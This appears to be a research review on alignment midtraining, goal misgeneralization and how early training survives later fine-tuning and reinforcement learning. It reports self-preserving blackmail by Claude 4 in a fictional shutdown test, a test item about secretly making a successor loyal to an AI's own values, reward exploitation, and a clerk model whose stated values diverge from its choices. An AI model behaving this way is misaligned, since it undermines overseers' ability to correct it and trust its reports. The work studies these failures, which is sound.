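The data largely determine whether broad misalignment appears. Nghiem and colleagues trained four models on the same 1,000 prompts about extreme sports, paired with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. The reckless answers led to misalignment rates of 7% to 26%, and the safe ones to at most 0.5%. The effects of format and inoculation show that how the data present a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself.

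The prior model has more to do with where the misalignment spreads and how far. In the same experiment, after training on identical reckless data, Qwen gave misaligned answers 7% of the time and Mistral 26%. The removal and injection results also suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice mostly strengthens something the model already represents. But the four models differ in architecture, size and training text, so the comparison can't show which of these differences made some models more vulnerable. Researchers also don't fully know where the persona comes from. Drake and Eberstadt could detect their direction in a base model, which suggests that it comes from pretraining, but modern pretraining text may include the output of earlier chatbots.

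The update method has the least consistent effect. It made a tenfold difference for insecure code in one model but little difference in smaller Qwen models, and the effect reversed with other data. A developer who chose full fine-tuning as a safety measure would pay much more for training and might get a more misaligned model.

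## Do goals and principles learned early survive later training?

Byrnes's argument about concealment depends partly on whether a goal that a model learns in one stage of training survives the next. If honest habits from pretraining last, occasional rewards for undetected lies may do little damage.

Research on learned goals began with agents trained in a single stage. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In a demonstration first posted in 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video-game levels where a coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Similarly, a simulated mouse sometimes ignored its cheese and went to the corner. Shah and colleagues argued in 2022 that even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent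 learns the correct goal. Regret-based training can prevent such errors, but studies of it don't show what happens when a second stage of training rewards a different goal.

### Mazes with coloured shapes

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how goals learned in two stages of training combine. The agents were small convolutional networks that learned by PPO to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in an eight-by-eight maze. Some agents trained on one goal object for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

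The researchers then placed each of the 298 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach.

Training had rewarded agents for reaching one object at a time, so their choices between unfamiliar objects could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a score s for each agent, with the chance of choosing A over B equal to

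1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

The agents' preferences were mostly coherent, although the reward didn't require them to be. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's usual choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. No set of scores can describe an agent with circular preferences, such as one that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

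On average, shape influenced these preferences more than colour did, which fits earlier findings about convolutional networks. For example, an agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Compared with an agent trained only on a red cross, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Early preferences could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the stages could therefore change the result considerably,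 though only when the two goals shared a colour or shape.

### How early preferences block later ones

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method called latent policy gradients, which replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. In its simplest form, each colour and each shape has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the two. An agent alone with a goal of value v reaches it with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

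Simulated training increases p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when p is one half, and τ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. The derivative of this quantity with respect to v is

(1 − τv)p(1 − p),

so training raises the goal's value until it reaches 1/τ and then stops. The goal's colour and shape share the increase in proportion to their salience, meaning how readily the network learns to value each one.

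For example, suppose 1/τ is 3, cross has a salience of 2, and red and diamond each have a salience of 1. All values start at zero. Training on a red cross raises its value by 3, adding 1 to red and 2 to cross. If training on a red diamond comes first, red and diamond each reach 1.5. The red cross then already has a value of 1.5, so the second stage adds only 1.5, with 0.5 going to red and 1 to cross.

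| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The order of training affects the agent's choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond. If blue has a value of zero, an agent that trained first on the red diamond picks the cross 38% of the times it reaches either object. With the stages reversed, it picks the cross 73% of the time. As in the two-weight model, the agent learns less from a stage if earlier training has already partly satisfied that stage's goal.

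The full version also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Its average prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version based only on the last stage and 0.368 for a model that gave every outcome equal probability. A version that included both stages but not their order had an error of 0.153. An agent's earlier goals therefore mattered a great deal, but the order of the stages explained little of the overall variation.

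These equations also suggest when an early goal will fade. In this model, a second stage with no distractor changes only the values of features in the new goal, so a blue diamond from the first stage keeps its value. If the blue diamond appears as an unrewarded distractor in the second stage, training also lowers its value.

The study used one network design and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent with a single seed. The goals it tested were simple combinations of colour and shape, and a language model's motives may not combine as simply.

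### The case for teaching principles through documents

Language models learn a lot about how AIs behave from their pretraining text, and developers can add to that text. Alignment midtraining continues pretraining on documents that describe principles for an AI or portray AIs that follow them. These documents are memos, articles or stories rather than conversations between a user and an assistant.

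Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training can't cover every situation, and they suspect that in situations it doesn't cover, a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI. They think this is why Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The model may have treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

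Supporters of midtraining therefore accept that safety training leaves some motives undetermined. They propose to choose the learner's bias through its data, without changing its architecture. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

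The improvement also lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage was meant to make the models harmless, so it rewarded much the same behaviour that the documents encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in tasks that encourage this.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, showing AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

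The models then answered questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. For example, an AI designing its successor could either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option, including on questions from textbooks that the researchers hadn't used to write documents.

| Text about AI | Questions used to write documents | Textbook questions |
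|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same fine-tuning on conversations and human-style preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model that had seen extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, so early text can evidently affect later training without simply passing on the behaviour it describes. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

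Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training gave a misalignment rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout, so they didn't have to come early in pretraining. The documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. The study did not repeat runs with different seeds because of limited resources, and it used no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

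In *Model Spec midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues tested whether documents can shape the lesson a model draws from later examples. They reported an agentic misalignment rate of 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning the model on examples that followed a written specification lowered the rate to 48%, and adding midtraining on documents about the specification before fine-tuning lowered it to 5%. Baines, Bostock and colleagues repeated some of the experiments in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) and got similar figures when they retested the released models.

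Another of Li's experiments fine-tuned models to favour cream cheese, after midtraining on documents that linked that preference either to affordability or to America. If fine-tuning draws on the documents, the two stages together should strengthen the wider value by more than the sum of their separate effects. If documents about America raise a pro-American score by 0.2 both with and without the cream-cheese examples, for instance, they have had an effect of their own but haven't changed what the examples teach. Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models and both values. They found a clear extra effect in six of the 12 combinations, a marginal one in another, and none distinguishable from zero in five.

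### A shipping clerk with two possible motives

Baines and colleagues also built a setting that let them control how later training conflicted with the documents. An AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews. Under a fictional charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, any required specialty, and fewer than three voyages that week. Tie-breaking rules then favour crews that have had less work. The charter never mentions price, so a clerk that follows it and a clerk that maximizes profit by taking the cheapest crew will often choose differently.

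One version of each model trained on documents about clerks who followed the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximized profit, and a control on unrelated text. After instruction tuning, each version trained on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous set, both motives always led to the same crew. The researchers then replaced 164 of these examples (2%) with cases where the motives led to different crews and the answer followed one of them.

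The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter on new assignments where the motives would lead to different actions. The charter and profit versions had each trained on 190 million tokens of text about their motive.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
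| Unrelated | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the same 8,192 examples produced a model that almost always followed the charter or one that almost never did, depending on the documents. But 164 examples favouring profit undid most of what the charter documents had taught. With conflicting examples, increasing the charter text to a billion tokens raised the result only from 13% to 17%.

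In the opposite conflict, examples favouring the charter only weakened the profit-trained model's preference. It still chose the profitable crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38%. Some answers in the conflict conditions were unreadable, including 38% of those from the profit-trained model after examples that favoured profit. Even so, the direction of the main result held in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

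The charter-trained model could still describe its charter after training on the conflicting examples. In conversation, the version that followed the charter 13% of the time described the rules, and claimed to prefer rules to profit, about as often as the version that followed it 90% of the time. A developer who tested these models only by asking about their values would have missed the difference. The conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price, so it followed the charter less often as the charter's crew became more expensive.

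#### Rules that only the documents taught

Midtraining might also help with rules that later examples don't cover. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, but only five of them decided the answer in fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues tested the other two on models fine-tuned entirely on examples that followed the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time when it had been midtrained on charter documents, compared with 19% for the control. The gain was smaller for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, at 37% compared with 26%. All versions, including the controls, followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly.

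Part of the documents' effect came from their worked examples. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the researchers replaced every worked example in the documents with the same amount of description. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% when the documents included worked examples and 22% without charter documents. This weakens the claim that describing principles is enough, because a worked example in a memo is close to a demonstration in a chat.

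A second setting gave a similar result. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning demonstrated four of the language's unusual rules but not four others that the documents had described. As training continued, the models used the demonstrated rules more and the others less.

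#### Replacing examples with rewards

The researchers then replaced the example assignments with reinforcement learning, using a newer 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both motives still led to the same rewarded crew in every training case. When the model answered without written reasoning, charter documents raised charter-following by 8 percentage points over the control, much less than after supervised fine-tuning. Both versions usually chose the cheapest crew.

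When the model reasoned in writing, the charter documents had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. The model often used the charter to narrow its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

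One possible explanation is that the two motives didn't earn equal rewards. Comparing prices takes some addition, while the charter requires several checks and tie-breaks in the right order. Even if both methods lead to the same crew when applied correctly, a model that makes more mistakes with the charter will earn less reward by trying to follow it. Reinforcement learning would then favour price because the model makes fewer mistakes with it. Supervised examples don't create this pressure in the same way, because they supply the right answer whatever method the model tries.

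### Why a few clear examples can be enough

A small calculation shows why 98% of the examples can offer no resistance to the other 2%. Suppose a model mixes two policies, one that always follows the charter and one that always maximizes profit, and let w be the weight on the charter. In an ambiguous case, both policies give the correct answer with certainty. The loss is therefore

−ln(w + (1 − w)) = 0,

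whatever the value of w, and so is its gradient. Ambiguous examples preserve the balance that earlier training set, but they don't defend it.

In a conflicting case where the answer favours profit, the loss is −ln(1 − w). If η is the log odds of the charter policy, ln(w/(1 − w)), then the gradient of this loss with respect to η is w. When 2% of the examples are of this kind, gradient descent with very small steps gives

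dη/dt = −0.02w.

The charter's weight, w, starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5 after about 150 units of time and to 0.13 after about 530. If every example favoured profit, each drop would take one fiftieth as long. The ambiguous examples slow the weight's decline but don't change its final value.

The same calculation suggests that a few examples favouring the charter would protect it. If 10% of the examples favour each motive, the opposing gradients balance at w = 0.5, whatever the starting weight. Baines and colleagues tried this mixture on GLM-4.5-Air and found that both kinds of midtraining lost most of their influence.

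A real model, unlike this one, could have learned the 164 conflicting cases as exceptions and followed the charter everywhere else. Maximizing profit was simpler because it fit all 8,192 examples, while the charter fit only 98%. The control's results also suggest that GLM already tended to favor profit, which may have made the change easier.

The repeated experiments on agentic misalignment had results more favorable to midtraining. With Qwen2.5, replacing 2% of the good examples with bad ones raised misalignment from 6% to 31% after midtraining, compared with 65% without midtraining. At 20% bad examples, the midtrained model reached 67%, about the same as the original model. Qwen3-32B changed more gradually and reached its original rate only when 80% of the examples were bad. Here the remaining examples did oppose the bad ones, so the calculation above would also predict more resistance.

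The clerk experiment could give supporters of behavioural training some encouragement. If pretraining has given a model an unwanted motive, a few well-chosen cases may be enough to correct its behaviour. But the method works just as well against a good motive. A company might midtrain a chatbot on honesty and then use graders who reward a pleasing falsehood in one case out of fifty. Those mistakes would train the chatbot against honesty, and the many cases where the true answer is also the one graders approve of would do nothing to prevent this.

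### When later training is unrelated

Early training can also lose its effect when later training doesn't directly conflict with it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to show more concern for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning when trained on about 3,000 documents, compared with 40% when trained on questions and answers. The documents contained far more relevant text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their format. The documents' advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

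The effects of the charter documents survived a much longer stage of unrelated instruction tuning, about 100 million tokens. The difference may come from the amount of relevant text in midtraining, roughly 5 million tokens for animals and 190 million for the charter. The two studies also used different models, training methods and tests, so this explanation is only a guess.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to the way companies train reasoning models. OpenAI used copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. It trained one copy on the documents Tice and colleagues had written about well-behaved AIs and another on those about badly behaved AIs. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason by training on mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks, with no safety training.

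On multiple-choice questions like those in the original study, the copies ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller. On most chat tests, the copies trained on the two kinds of document scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. In one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about well-behaved ones. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

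OpenAI suggests that opposite kinds of documents about AIs may both make alignment more salient to a model, so that it learns good behaviour more readily from later rewards. This could explain why the documents did not have opposite effects, as they should have if the model had mainly learned to imitate the AIs they describe. Alignment improved on most of the chat tests during reinforcement learning, even though the rewards were for solving problems.

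This result is evidence against training on one kind of document, fictional stories about individual choices. Anthropic's documents also explained the principles behind Claude's behaviour, and its later training rewarded harmlessness, so the two companies' results don't directly contradict each other.

### What the larger experiments leave out

None of these papers reports a frontier-scale test in which reinforcement learning sometimes rewards a model for breaking the principles it learned in midtraining. Kutasov and colleagues used production-style training, but their rewards were consistent with the documents. OpenAI rewarded problem-solving and didn't vary how often training rewarded misbehaviour. Baines and colleagues controlled the amount of conflict, but used a fictional task, a few thousand short examples and mostly one seed per condition.

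A more informative experiment would train several copies of a large model on a written set of principles and several others on the same amount of unrelated text. All of them would then go through long reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks, with a known share of tests that a model can pass only by cheating. Researchers could vary that share from zero upwards and measure cheating and deception on other kinds of task. They should observe the models' actions as well as ask about their values, because the clerk's conversation revealed so little about its choices.

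Some runs of the experiment should also repeat the midtraining documents during or after reinforcement learning, because existing results don't show that early is the best time to teach principles. If making 2% of the tests faulty undid most of the benefit, as it did for the clerk, developers would need either far more accurate rewards or a steady supply of examples that favour the principles. If the benefit faded as slowly as it did in Qwen3, midtraining could make up for a fair number of reward errors.
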